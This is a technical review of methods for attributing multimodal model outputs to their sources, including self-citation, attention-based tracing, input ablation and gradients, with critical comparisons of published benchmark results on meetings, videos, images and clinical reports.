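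The next experiment used activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run into the other and measures how much the model's tendency to cite changes. The word "Uganda" in the question is identical in both runs, yet replacing the model's internal vector at that word alone was enough to restore or break the citation. The vector apparently encodes that the same name has already appeared in the document. The vectors at the answer mattered less than one would expect if the citation depended on how the model found the answer.

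A further experiment amplified the components that promote citing by a factor of 1.2. This restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were right. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may cite in parallel with answering, using shallow cues such as matching names.

The evidence for the cue is stronger than the evidence for the parallel process. The experiments did not trace how the model computes the answer, so they could not show how far the two computations overlap. The data also made name matching look effective, because when a document is either about Uganda's capital or about something else entirely, the model only needs to find a matching name. A document about Uganda that leaves out the capital would be a better test. On HotpotQA, where questions need several documents, the model cited exactly the right set in only 0.1% of cases, or 2.4%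 with amplification.

### Writing down a time

All of these experiments used text, where the model can cite a passage by copying its number from the prompt. It can cite numbered images the same way. Citing a time span in a recording is harder because there is often no timestamp to copy. The model has to work out from a token's position how many seconds have passed, then write the result in digits. The text timestamps in Qwen3.8-Omni's input should help.

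Ordinary training is also poorly suited to numbers. Suppose an event starts at 20 seconds. An answer of "19" is one second off but has both digits wrong, while "29" is nine seconds off but has one digit right. Training with the usual loss raises the probability of the correct digit in each place, regardless of how far the other digits are from it.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGround*, asked whether models that give wrong times for an event failed to find it, or found it but wrote the wrong times. They described an event in a video, had the model write its start and end times, and compared this interval with one derived from the model's attention. To get the second interval, they took the attention from the last prompt token to all picture and sound tokens in one middle-to-late layer, summed it for each time step, and selected the shortest continuous stretch containing half of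 the total.

They scored each interval by intersection over union (IoU), the length of its overlap with the true interval divided by the total length the two cover together. If the event lasts from 10 to 20 seconds and the model writes 15 to 25, the overlap is 5 seconds, the total is 15 seconds and the IoU is 0.33. The table gives results for 500 examples from each of two datasets, with IoU multiplied by 100.

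| Model | Attention better, AVID | Attention better, LongVALE | Mean IoU of written times, AVID | Mean IoU of written times, LongVALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 73.9% | 78.3% | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, fine-tuned | 57.7% | 60.0% | 17.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 75.7% | 72.1% | 6.2 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 65.0% | 69.7% | 14.1 | 10.6 |
| OLA | 73.0% | 70.3% | 10.3 | 7.7 |

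Attention was closer to the ground truth in every row. The percentages leave out ties, which include clips where both intervals miss the event, and there may have been many of these because the written times were so poor. The attention also came from a layer where it matched the labels well, but it was still closer in most of the untied cases when Chen and colleagues varied the layer for the 3B model.

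Attention's advantage shrinks once a model has been trained to write times, and it disappears for one fine-tuned model in the paper's appendix. On AVID, that model's written times had a mean IoU of 31.1, against 29.8 for its attention. Attention averaged 40.0 on the clips where it scored higher and 37.9 on those where it scored lower, while the written times averaged 5.9 and 68.5. The written times were therefore either good or nearly useless, while attention was roughly right in both groups. Chen and colleagues say attention was ahead on more of the untied clips here too, but their averages contradict this. Attention led by 34.1 points on average when it scored higher and trailed by 30.6 when it scored lower, so its overall mean could be lower only if it scored higher on fewer clips.

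Finding an event that a user describes is a different task from naming the source of one's own sentence. The two are similar, however, when a user asks about a recording after the model has answered, because the model must then find the moment that a given sentence describes. A model without special training that names the wrong seconds may have located roughly the right ones but reported them incorrectly. Even so, attention to those seconds before the answer begins doesn't show that the answer depends on them.

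Long videos also limit how precisely a model can cite what it saw. Chen and colleagues built their model on Qwen2.5-Omni, and in the configuration they describe, the frames of any video longer than a minute fill at most 30 time steps. Each step in a ten-minute video covers 20 seconds, so a visual citation to a single second would be largely guesswork.

### Training models to cite what they use

The best reply to the worry about training is to reward something other than plausibility. Chuang and colleagues score a citation by what happens to the statement when they change the input. Let $E_i$ be the cited sentences and $x \setminus E_i$ the input without them. The first part of the score is how much less probable the statement becomes when the cited sentences disappear:

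$$\log P(r_i \mid x) - \log P(r_i \mid x \setminus E_i)$$

The second part is how well its probability holds up when only the cited sentences remain:

$$\log P(r_i \mid E_i) - \log P(r_i \mid x)$$

When the two parts are added, $\log P(r_i \mid x)$ cancels, which leaves

$$\text{Reward}(e_i) = \log P(r_i \mid E_i) - \log P(r_i \mid x \setminus E_i)$$

Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.20 with the full document, 0.02 without the cited sentences and 0.25 with only those sentences. The first part of the reward is 2.30 and the second is 0.22, for a total of about 2.53. If the model learned the fact in training, all three probabilities might be 0.20. The reward is then zero for the right citation, a wrong one or none, so it does not penalize unnecessary citations.

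The method samples ten candidate citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues then trained the model to prefer the selected citations over its original ones. The selected citations tended to be longer, which would have taught the model simply to cite more, so the researchers padded shorter originals with random nearby sentences.

The starting model was LongCite-8B, which had already been trained to cite sentences of long documents. The new training raised its average citation F1 over five datasets from 73.8 to 77.9, and also picking the best of ten candidates when answering raised it to 79.1. GPT-4o judged whether the citations supported the statements. Rewarding reliance therefore improved support, which suggests that the two largely coincide in questions about long documents. The F1 score doesn't measure whether the citations also became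 more accurate about reliance where the two differ.

SelfCite's experiments covered only text. Its reward needs only probabilities computed with parts of the input hidden, so one could also compute it for images or seconds of sound, though this would require extra runs during training. Training on images and video has mostly used labels that mark which parts of the input support the answer. *VISA* (2024) trained vision-language models to answer questions from screenshots of documents and to draw a box around the region that supports the answer. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on labelled event times, with additional loss terms that pull the times the model writes towards its attention and pull both towards the labels. On UnAV-100, a set of videos with sound not used for training, mean IoU rose from 20.1 to 32.2 with ordinary fine-tuning on the same training data and to 35.7 with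 the additional terms, so most of the gain came from training on labelled times. Benchmarks for multimodal citations, such as MuRGAt and MAVIS, also check whether the cited inputs support the output.

### When only text comes back

Many people use models through a service that returns only text, so they can't inspect attention. They can compute embedding similarity, or remove parts of the input and run the model again, but without probabilities a rerun only shows whether the wording changed. Asking the model which inputs it used is the only option that uses the model itself and takes little compute.

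Self-attribution can work well for finding support if the model is strong. In Chuang and colleagues' comparison, asking for citations gave an average F1 of 19.7 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 40.4 with the 70B version, 65.6 with GPT-4o and 67.2 with Claude 3 Sonnet. ContextCite, which estimates reliance by removing random parts of the input, reached 64.3 with 32 runs of the 8B Llama model and 68.9 with 256. The comparison is loose because the models wrote different answers, but asking a strong model seems to find supporting text about as well as rerunning a weak one hundreds of times.

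The same holds to a degree for video with sound. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, for the times of events, it reached a mean IoU of 46.6 on LongVALE and 44.1 on UnAV-100, compared with 37.5 and 35.7 for their own specially trained 7B model. Their model beat Gemini on AVID, 65.9 to 47.0, but it had been trained on other videos from AVID.

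## Methods that read or test the generation itself

Generation-aware methods do not need the model to describe its sources, so they can find usable time spans even when the model is bad at stating times. Most methods that read a model's internals start from attention weights, which the model computes anyway.

### Votes from single tokens

In the first version of OmniTrace, Yan and colleagues trace each token as the model writes it. For token $t$, every earlier position $i$ has a score $a_t(i)$. The method adds up the scores within each source unit $S_j$ and assigns the token to the unit with the highest total:

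$$\hat{s}(t) = \arg\max_{S_j} \sum_{i \in S_j} a_t(i)$$

The winning total also serves as the token's confidence. The scores can be attention weights averaged over all layers and heads, attention weights from the last layer only, or a combination of attention and gradients.

These assignments are noisy, so the method filters them. Each token's vote for its unit is a weight for its word class times its confidence, which can be raised to a power. Nouns, names and numbers weigh more than function words. The method then calculates each unit's share of the sentence's votes and its strongest run, which is the largest block of votes from consecutive tokens. It ranks the units by a mix of the two and selects them in order, skipping any unit with too small a share unless it has a strong run. It stops once the selected units cover a set proportion of the votes.

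Here is an invented example for the boiling-water clip, with a weight of 1 for content words and 0.3 for the rest:

| Token | Top unit | Confidence | Word weight | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | second 1 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| water | second 4 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| boils | second 4 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| at | second 7 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 100 | second 5 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| °C | second 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |

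Second 5 has 52% of the votes and second 4 has 43%. Seconds 1 and 7 have less than 3% each, so a minimum share of 5% removes them. Second 6 also shows the thermometer, but the method cannot select it because it did not rank first for any token. The method would leave it out even if it had narrowly missed first place for every token.

The method also has to assign each token to some unit of the input, even if the token came from somewhere else. In "That is 212 °F", the number follows from the previous sentence of the output, and the model may place most of its attention there. The confidence for every input unit is then low. But the method divides the votes by their total for the sentence, so a sentence whose tokens all have low confidence still gets sources.

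Word class is a rough guide to which tokens depend on the input. *FG-TRACER* (Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues, 2026) blocked attention from a model's text positions to the image and measured how much less probable each word of its caption became. In LLaVA 1.5, "of" lost only 2.5% of its probability, as expected of a function word, but "while" lost 50.1%. The noun "food" lost only 1.3%, because the model mostly wrote it in stock phrases such as "a plate of food". A filter based on word class would therefore keep "food" and discard "while".

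### Adding up attention mass

The revised version of OmniTrace works with attention mass instead of votes. With $a_t(i)$ as the attention weight that token $t$ places on position $i$, and $T$ as the tokens of the sentence, the mass on unit $S_j$ from one token and from the whole sentence is

$$m_t(j) = \sum_{i \in S_j} a_t(i), \qquad M(j) = \sum_{t \in T} m_t(j)$$

The method names a unit if its attention mass is at least 1.5 times the mean mass of the other units of the same modality. Suppose the eight seconds of a clip have masses of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.08, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. For second 4, the other seven average 0.039, so the threshold is 0.058 and second 4 passes. Second 5 also passes. Second 6 has a threshold of 0.064 and fails, though slightly more attention would have been enough.

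Comparing units only within a modality avoids the problem that embedding similarity has with images and passages, but the rule also limits how many units can be selected. In a modality with $n$ units, a unit passes exactly when it holds at least $1.5/(n+0.5)$ of the modality's total mass, so at most about two thirds of the units can pass. The 
claim "No alarm goes off during the experiment" depends on the whole recording, which the rule could never return.

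Summing attention over positions matters because images and words occupy very different numbers of positions. Suppose one second of video fills 300 positions and receives 0.3 of an output token's attention, spread evenly, while a single text token receives 0.05. The video receives six times as much attention as the text token, but each of its positions has a weight of only 0.001, so a method that compares only peak weights would choose the text.

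The sum is itself biased towards large units. If a model spreads its attention evenly, a passage of 100 tokens collects ten times the mass of a passage of 10. In the revised version of OmniTrace, mass had a correlation of 0.51 with unit size. Some correlation is reasonable, since a longer passage contains more that a model could use. But the correlation fell to 0.08 when the method used trained attention heads, which suggests that most of it came from summing over more positions. Averaging over positions would remove the advantage, but it would penalize a long passage in which only one number matters. The bias should be small among one-second units of the same recording, which are nearly equal in size, and larger among passages and images.

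### Choosing which heads to trust

Averaging attention weights over all heads mixes heads that behave very differently. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which the model Phi-3.5-mini, given a football report, wrote that a kicker made field goals from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 placed high weights on exactly those three numbers in the report, while a head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 placed theirs on unrelated parts of the text.

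*MultAttnAttrib* uses labelled examples to select useful attention heads. Its probe set has 90 questions about long documents, each with an answer and the passage or images that support it. For each question, the model processes the document twice, once unchanged and once with the evidence replaced by material from another document. The replacement has the same length or image size, so every other token keeps its position. A head scores well if its attention to the evidence positions drops when the evidence is replaced. The method multiplies this drop by a factor that is near zero for heads that spread their attention evenly, sums the results over all probes, and keeps the highest-scoring heads.

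To attribute an answer, the model processes the document, question and answer in one pass. The method averages attention across the selected heads, then scores each image by the mean attention over its tokens and the text by the mean over a sliding window. It rescales these scores to a range of 0 to 1 and applies separate thresholds for images and text, chosen to maximize F1 on the probes. If nothing passes, it returns the highest-scoring unit.

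Few of the 1,536 heads in Qwen3-VL-30B matter. About 80% scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fewer than 2% scored above 0.6. The best heads for text and the best heads for images are only partly the same. The reported overlaps imply that the two lists share one of their top four heads and 11 of their top 20.

*MultAttnAttrib* describes its head selection as causal, which is true only in a narrow sense. The experiment shows that changing the evidence changes a head's attention, but it doesn't measure whether the answer depends on that head. The labels also mark which evidence supports an answer, and the answers come from the dataset rather than the model under study. The procedure therefore selects heads that are good at finding evidence for a given sentence.

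AT2, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, learns from reliance instead and needs no labels. It gives each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores a unit by the weighted sum of the attention it receives:

$$\text{score}(j) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \, M_{\ell h}(j)$$

Here $M_{\ell h}(j)$ is the mass on unit $j$ in that head alone, averaged over the tokens of the sentence. To learn the coefficients, the researchers hid a random half of the input tokens in each of 2,000 examples, repeating this 32 times per example. They recorded the probability of the model's original text each time, then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the scores of the remaining tokens and those probabilities. Coefficients learned from general instruction data worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and those learned on single tokens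 also worked for sentences.

AT2's experiments covered only text. The revised version of OmniTrace includes a variant with trained heads for multimodal input. Its paper also discusses two other recent methods, vStream and VTrace.

### Hiding parts of the input

Leave-one-out measures reliance almost by definition. For each unit, one hides it, keeps the model's text fixed, and records the loss of log-probability:

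$$\text{LOO}(j) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x \setminus S_j)$$

It works poorly when inputs are redundant. Suppose a model gets its figure from the thermometer, which is visible in seconds 4, 5 and 6. If any one of those seconds is removed, the other two still show the reading, so all three score near zero even though the model relies on them together. Neighbouring seconds of video nearly always resemble each other, so this should happen far more often in video than in text.

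ContextCite deals with redundancy by hiding many units at once. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, draw random on-off vectors $v$, in which each unit has an even chance of staying. For each vector they compute the probability $f(v)$ of the original text and convert it to a logit, $g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$, which can take any value and so suits a linear model better. They then fit

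$$g(v) \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

and use the weights $w_j$ as the attribution scores. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, adds a penalty on the size of the weights that sets most of them to exactly zero. This works because a sentence usually depends on only a few sources, and it lets the method handle many units with few runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

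In the thermometer example, hiding second 4 now has an effect whenever seconds 5 and 6 are also hidden, which is a quarter of the time. If hiding all three lowers the logit by $G$, each second gets a weight of about $G/4$ before the penalty shrinks it, which is enough to identify them. But the linear model adds up separate effects, so it cannot represent the fact that any one of the three seconds is sufficient. It predicts a loss of $G/4$ when one second is hidden, where the true loss is zero, and $3G/4$ when all three are hidden, where the true loss is $G$.

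Both methods keep the earlier sentences of the answer in place when they test a later one, so they will probably return nothing for "That is 212 °F".

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, apply the idea to regions of a single image. Their method, EAGLE, cuts the picture into up to 64 irregular patches and looks for a set $S$ that is both sufficient and necessary for the chosen tokens. With $V$ for all patches together, it maximizes

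$$F(S) = \sum_t p(y_t \mid S) + \sum_t \bigl(1 - p(y_t \mid V \setminus S)\bigr)$$

where both terms also depend on the prompt and the text so far. The first sum is high if the selected patches are enough to produce the words, and the second is high if the words become improbable without them. Chuang and colleagues' reward for citations combines the same two tests. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so EAGLE is greedy: it picks the best single patch, then the best patch to add to it, and so on until it has ranked them all.

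EAGLE also uses the ranking to test whether a word came from the picture or from general knowledge. It puts the patches back in order of importance and tracks how far the word's probability rises above its lowest point. A flat curve means the picture made no difference. Comparing only the full picture with no picture can miss a strong effect, because the probability may rise as patches return and then fall back to its starting level.

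### Gradients

A gradient shows how fast the probability of the text would change if one altered an input vector slightly. A common score adds up the size of this gradient over the positions of a unit, where $e_i$ is the input vector at position $i$:

$$\text{score}(j) = \sum_{i \in S_j} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \log P(y \mid x)}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_1$$

Gradients score all units for one sentence in a single backward pass, so they take less compute than leave-one-out. However, they measure the effect of tiny changes to a unit, which can differ from the effect of removing it. If a model is already certain of its text, small changes to a source may have almost no effect even though removing the source would change the output.

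Memory is the bigger obstacle for recordings and video. A normal pass can discard most intermediate results as it moves from layer to layer, but a backward pass needs them from every layer and for every position. Full attention weights are especially large. Five minutes of sound in Qwen2.5-Omni is 7,500 tokens, so one head's attention table has 56 million entries and takes about 112 megabytes at two bytes per entry, and a model has hundreds of heads. In the first version of OmniTrace, Yan and colleagues ran their gradient variant on audio clips averaging 12.5 seconds, but not on meetings averaging five minutes or videos averaging 32 seconds.

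Attribution can take a lot of memory or time even for a single image. In Chen and colleagues' tests on captions from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the gradient method IGOS++ needed 96.9 GB of memory and took 63 seconds per caption, while EAGLE needed 17.7 GB and took 436 seconds.

### Whether attention explains anything

Since at least 2019, researchers have debated whether attention explains a model's outputs. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not correlate well with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that one could often change the weights substantially while the output stayed nearly the same. Serrano and Smith found that attention weights predict the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients predict it better.

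The objection makes sense because an attention weight does not show whether the content a head mixes in affects the model's later computation. Averaged attention therefore gives inconsistent results. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests of ContextCite, it came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

AT2 is the best reply to this objection because it measures the link between attention and reliance. Its head coefficients predicted the effects of hiding text about as well as running many such tests on each example, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging failed. Attention weights therefore contain information about reliance, but the heads that carry it must be learned separately for each model. An untrained average may not work on a new model, and the only way to find out is to test it by hiding inputs.

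The first version of OmniTrace gives weaker evidence for untrained attention. Yan and colleagues took 200 multiple-choice questions about images and examined the sentence in which the model stated its answer. The answer option in the prompt that received the most votes was the one the model chose in 93.84% of cases, compared with about 25% by chance. But a sentence that states an answer usually repeats the wording of the option, and the source of copied words is probably the easiest to trace. The result is little evidence that the votes find the right picture.

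### Evidence that arrives indirectly

A second objection concerns the route that information takes. In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answers multiple-choice questions about videos with sound. They blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens, seven layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the answer letter fell. Picture and sound tokens first exchanged information in the early and middle layers. The combined information then passed to the question's tokens, which come after the video, and from there to the final position in the late layers. Blocking the direct path from the video to the final position had almost no effect.

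If that happens generally, an answer's attention to the video is a poor record of where its content came from. It can also be misleading. Attention to the video jumped at layer 31, but it went to a few attention sinks, positions that attract large weights regardless of what they contain. Blocking all text from attending to pictures and sound in layer 31 and every later layer changed accuracy from 42.24% to 42.52%. One variant of the first OmniTrace reads only the last of these layers.

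Free text behaves differently, however. Saporita and colleagues ran similar experiments on captions and on step-by-step reasoning about charts. Long texts need a correction, because the probability of a whole text is a product over its tokens. If each of 125 tokens becomes 5% less probable, the product falls by 99.84%, and almost any intervention looks catastrophic. They therefore compared the probability per token, where $p$ is the probability of the text before blocking, $\hat{p}$ the probability after it, and $L$ the number of tokens:

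$$\Delta = \frac{\hat{p}^{1/L} - p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}}$$

This gives a fall of 5%. In all three models that Saporita and colleagues tested, information from the image moved into the text positions in the early and middle layers, as in the video study. But when the models wrote captions, information also continued to flow directly from the image in later layers. On every task, this direct flow was stronger in the final layers of Qwen2.5-VL than in those of the other two models. Attention from a caption's words to the image is therefore more informative than the multiple-choice results suggest. This may be why the last-layer variant of OmniTrace still agreed fairly well with labels on some tasks.

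Step-by-step answers are harder to attribute. Once the model had written its reasoning about a chart, the final answer depended mainly on that reasoning and very little on the chart. Attention from the final answer to the chart would therefore miss the answer's main source. One would have to trace the answer to the reasoning and then the reasoning to the chart. AT2 can do the first step because it can treat a model's written reasoning as a source.

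Some methods handle indirect routes better than others. *MultAttnAttrib* averages attention over the tokens of the question as well as the answer, so it can detect evidence that has passed into the question's tokens, but this also means that part of the score is the same for every sentence of an answer. Attention rollout is meant to follow indirect routes by combining attention across layers, but Yan and colleagues left it out of the first OmniTrace because it can require full attention tables for long inputs. Hiding a unit before the first layer avoids the problem because it cuts off every route from that unit.

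### What the methods cost

The table gives computation in passes, where a pass is one run of the model over the input and a finished text. A pass is much faster than generating the text because the model processes all the tokens at once.

| Method | Set-up, once per model | Extra work per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniTrace, votes or untrained mass | none | none if the weights are saved during writing, otherwise one pass | attention weights |
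| MultAttnAttrib | 90 labelled questions, two passes each to select heads | one pass | attention weights |
| AT2 | about 64,000 passes | less than half a pass | attention weights or internal vectors |
| Gradient size | none | one forward pass and a backward pass per sentence | the full model |
| Leave-one-out | none | one pass per unit | token probabilities |
| ContextCite | none | typically 32 to 256 passes | token probabilities |
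| EAGLE with 64 patches | none | 2,080 evaluations | token probabilities |

AT2's one-time set-up takes as many passes as ContextCite would use for 2,000 answers at 32 runs each. *MultAttnAttrib* was faster than self-attribution, taking an average of 2.2 seconds per question, compared with 15.7 seconds when the same model wrote out its citations. Its peak memory use was also 15 GB lower.

Leave-one-out and ContextCite can each use the same runs for all sentences of an answer, because one pass gives the probability of every token. Leave-one-out is slow when the input has many units, because it needs a run for each one. *AttriBoT* (2024) collects ways to speed it up, such as scoring large blocks before the sentences inside them, or using a smaller model as a stand-in. Smaller stand-ins reproduce the original model's attributions less faithfully, as expected if models rely on different inputs.

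EAGLE needs $n(n+1)/2$ evaluations to rank $n$ units, and each evaluation covers two versions of the input, one with only the selected units and one without them. An image with 64 patches takes 2,080 evaluations, but an hour-long recording split into one-second units takes about 6.5 million, so a long recording would first need a shortlist of units.

Access is often the tighter limit. A service that returns only text provides none of the access listed in the table. Even with an open model, the attention weights may be unavailable, because fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store all of them. AT2 recomputes the weights it needs from the model's internal vectors, and on Llama-3.1-8B it still took less than half the time of a single pass.

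## Comparisons with reference labels for images, documents, audio and video

Three studies have compared attention-based methods with self-attribution, embedding similarity or both by scoring them against reference labels. Each reports that attention agrees with the labels best. Its lead is large in some settings and disappears in others, and part of it comes from how the researchers set up the labels, self-attribution and embedding similarity.

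### Where the labels come from

Labelling by hand is slow. To label a summary of a five-minute meeting, for example, someone has to find the seconds of the meeting that support each sentence. All three studies therefore used models for most of the labelling.

For the first version of OmniTrace, Yan and colleagues collected 759 examples from six datasets and had Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiniCPM-o 4.5 respond to them. GPT-5.2 labelled the responses about text and images, and Gemini 3 labelled those about audio and video. Four hired experts then reviewed about a quarter of the examples, and their overall agreement with these labels was 88.17%. In summaries of illustrated conversations, the F1 between the experts and the labelling models was 94.30 for images and 83.04 for text. It was 81.75 for questions about audio clips and 85.28 for questions about videos.

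These numbers are good, but the check covered only Qwen's responses, and the numbers would be too high if the experts saw the models' labels before deciding. The time labels are the most doubtful. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to locate events in videos, it reached a mean IoU of 44 to 47, equivalent to an F1 of at most about 64. The OmniTrace videos average only 32 seconds, though, which should make events easier to locate.

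In the second study, *Cite-While-You-Generate*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had models summarize conversations between doctors and patients, some with a photograph, and condense the findings of radiology reports into a short "impression". The study shares its first author with OmniTrace. The first version of the paper used 519 examples. The current version, in which the method is named ClinTrace, uses 3,265 examples labeled by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers checked 100 text chunks by hand.

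*MultAttnAttrib* instead starts with the evidence and then generates the question. A model received a passage, an image or a pair of the two from a long PDF and wrote a question and answer about it, and that source material became the label. Further model calls removed weak items, leaving 698 from only 20 documents, with 90 used to set up the method and 608 to test it.

A label of this kind records one supporting source, but there may be others. If another page repeats the same fact, a method that cites that page loses points for a correct citation. The same problem affects images, since many of the documents contain near-duplicates. Scores were lowest on academic documents, with an overall F1 of 0.54 compared with 0.74 on legal ones. The paper attributes this to academic texts repeatedly restating their material, which is plausible, although there were only two legal documents.

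### Meetings, audio clips and videos

The first version of OmniTrace tested three ways of scoring tokens, and the best choice depended on the model. This table gives the results of attention averaged over all layers for Qwen and of attention from the last layer for MiniCPM:

| Task | Measure | Qwen2.5-Omni, all layers | MiniCPM-o 4.5, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of illustrated conversations | text F1 | 75.66 | 37.32 |
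| Summaries of illustrated conversations | image F1 | 76.59 | 76.46 |
| Summaries of meetings | Time-F1 | 83.12 | 49.21 |
| Questions about audio clips | Time-F1 | 49.90 | 41.06 |

On questions about videos, Qwen's Time-F1 was 40.16.

The meeting summaries gave the most striking result. Self-attribution scored 4.43 on the same Qwen summaries, against 83.12 for attention. A trivial method helps in interpreting these numbers. If a share $p$ of a recording supports a sentence, naming the whole recording gives a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so

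$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Scoring 83.12 this way would require 71% of the meeting to support a typical sentence, which is unlikely, so attention did locate evidence. Scoring 4.43 would require support to cover only 2.3% of the meeting, or about seven seconds out of five minutes, so Qwen's own time spans were probably worse than no spans at all.

The same formula makes the results on short clips look weaker. The audio clips average 12.5 seconds, so selecting the whole clip would match attention's score of 49.90 if about four seconds supported a typical sentence. For the videos, eight seconds out of 32 would be enough to match 40.16. The supporting spans may be shorter, because the labelling prompt asked for the shortest spans that contain the evidence, but these scores are not far above what a method could get without locating the evidence.

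The comparison between attention and asking the model is also confounded on meetings, because the two methods had different inputs. OmniTrace chose among segments from a speech recognizer, each with a start and end time. The model got only the audio file and had to produce the times itself, which models of this size do badly even when they have found the right moment. People and models that label meetings tend to start and end spans where someone starts and stops talking, and the recognizer provides those boundaries. Yan and colleagues say on their project page that good speech segments improve audio attribution dramatically.

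A fairer test would have given the model a numbered list of the same segments and asked it to pick some. The task would then be to cite a passage by number, which is much easier for models. Attention might still score much higher, but without such a test, the 79-point gap reflects the benefits of both attention and a speech recognizer.

A second problem affects every self-attribution score in the study, because the same prompt was used for self-attribution and for labelling. If GPT-5.2 had written the summaries of illustrated conversations, its self-attribution would have matched the reference labels, apart from random variation, and it would have scored close to 100. The low scores of the 7B and 9B models are therefore weak evidence against self-attribution by larger models.

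### Images in conversations

The small models were better at self-attribution on questions about images. Self-attribution scored an F1 of 61.03, compared with 56.60 for attention averaged over all layers and 65.44 for last-layer attention. Yan and colleagues write that their approach "consistently" gives more stable and coherent explanations than self-attribution and embedding similarity. But someone who had picked the all-layers variant because it did so well on Qwen's meeting summaries would have got a higher score on these questions with self-attribution. A single F1 score also doesn't measure stability, which requires changing something and running the method again.

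For summaries of illustrated conversations, attention achieved an image F1 of 76.59, compared with 40.60 for self-attribution. But this lead depends almost entirely on the filters that OmniTrace applies to the votes of single tokens. Without them, attention's image F1 falls to about 20, half that of self-attribution. Yan and colleagues found that switching off just one filter, so that function words counted as much as nouns and numbers, reduced the image F1 to 20.79, while the scores for text, audio and video barely changed.

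The paper's explanation is that attention to images is sparse and noisy, so words such as "the" scatter votes over irrelevant pictures. This is consistent with attention to a picture being spread over hundreds of positions. Still, one change to the word weights caused a 56-point drop. Raw votes did not identify the right pictures, and weights that work this well for one model and one kind of conversation may not work for another.

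Embedding similarity did worse than random selection on images. This is probably because it used the same cut-off for images as for text, which is too strict for images.

The first version of Yan, Nguyen and colleagues' clinical study shows what CLIP can do without a threshold. Each conversation had one photograph, and the task was to decide which summary sentence should cite it. The embedding baseline gave the photograph to the sentence with the highest cosine, and the attention method gave it to the sentence whose tokens attended to it most. A second attention method replaced the photograph with a one-sentence caption and treated the caption as text. These are the percentages of correct image citations:

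| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the image | 75.47 | 81.49 |
| Attention to a caption | 77.85 | 65.13 |
| Embedding similarity | 76.53 | 73.77 |
| Self-attribution | 44.64 | 35.44 |

Embedding similarity matched attention with Qwen2.5-VL and fell between the two attention methods with LLaVA-NeXT. The task suits CLIP because it involves ranking sentences for one image, not ranking images against text passages. It is also easier than choosing among many pictures. Still, these results suggest that the below-random result in OmniTrace reflects the cut-off much more than the embeddings.

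### Clinical text

The clinical study also has a large comparison on plain text, and its two versions give very different pictures of embedding similarity. In the first version, the text-only part consisted of 100 conversations and 156 radiology reports:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, F1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, exact match | LLaVA-NeXT, F1 | LLaVA-NeXT, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 76.33 | 58.70 | 62.28 | 23.33 |
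| Embedding similarity | 72.14 | 41.72 | 63.85 | 13.52 |
| Self-attribution | 40.06 | 27.84 | 42.61 | 23.50 |

Embedding similarity was four points behind attention on F1 for Qwen2.5-VL and slightly ahead for LLaVA-NeXT. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues write that their method "still leads" on LLaVA-NeXT, but it leads only over embeddings and only on exact match, where self-attribution scores slightly higher than both. Attention's clearest advantage is that it returns the complete correct list more often with Qwen2.5-VL. A similarity threshold tends to let in neighbouring sentences on the same topic, which lowers F1 only slightly but prevents an exact match.

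The attention and embedding methods both benefited from tuning. The researchers chose the attention settings by trying many combinations on the text-only examples themselves, and reported only the best configuration for embeddings. Self-attribution had no setting to tune. It also reused the labelling set-up, so it has the same weakness as in OmniTrace.

In the current version, ClinTrace has a text F1 of 92.15 on radiology reports. Self-attribution and embedding similarity score 28.54 and 34.89, barely more than the 27.34 of a random choice. Taken alone, this is the strongest result for attention in the three studies.

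The near-random score is hard to reconcile with embedding similarity's average of 72.14 in the first version. Even if embedding similarity had scored 100 on all 100 conversations, that average would require a score of about 54 on the 156 radiology reports, assuming that every example counted equally. Its score on the reports therefore can't have been near random in that version. A near-random score is also surprising given the texts. In one example from the current version, a report says that a catheter "ends at low SVC" (a large vein near the heart), and the summary says that it "terminates in low SVC". Almost any text encoder should match those two sentences.

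The two versions differ in the models, the labels and the size of the test set, so the drop could have several causes, including a badly placed threshold. Whatever the cause, a baseline that performs like a random choice on near-paraphrases does not fairly represent what embeddings can do, so the gap of more than 57 points is not a reliable measure of attention's advantage over embedding similarity on radiology reports. The score of 92.15 is high and does not depend on the baselines, but the test material is easy because many impressions copy a finding almost word for word, and attention is easiest to trace for copied words.

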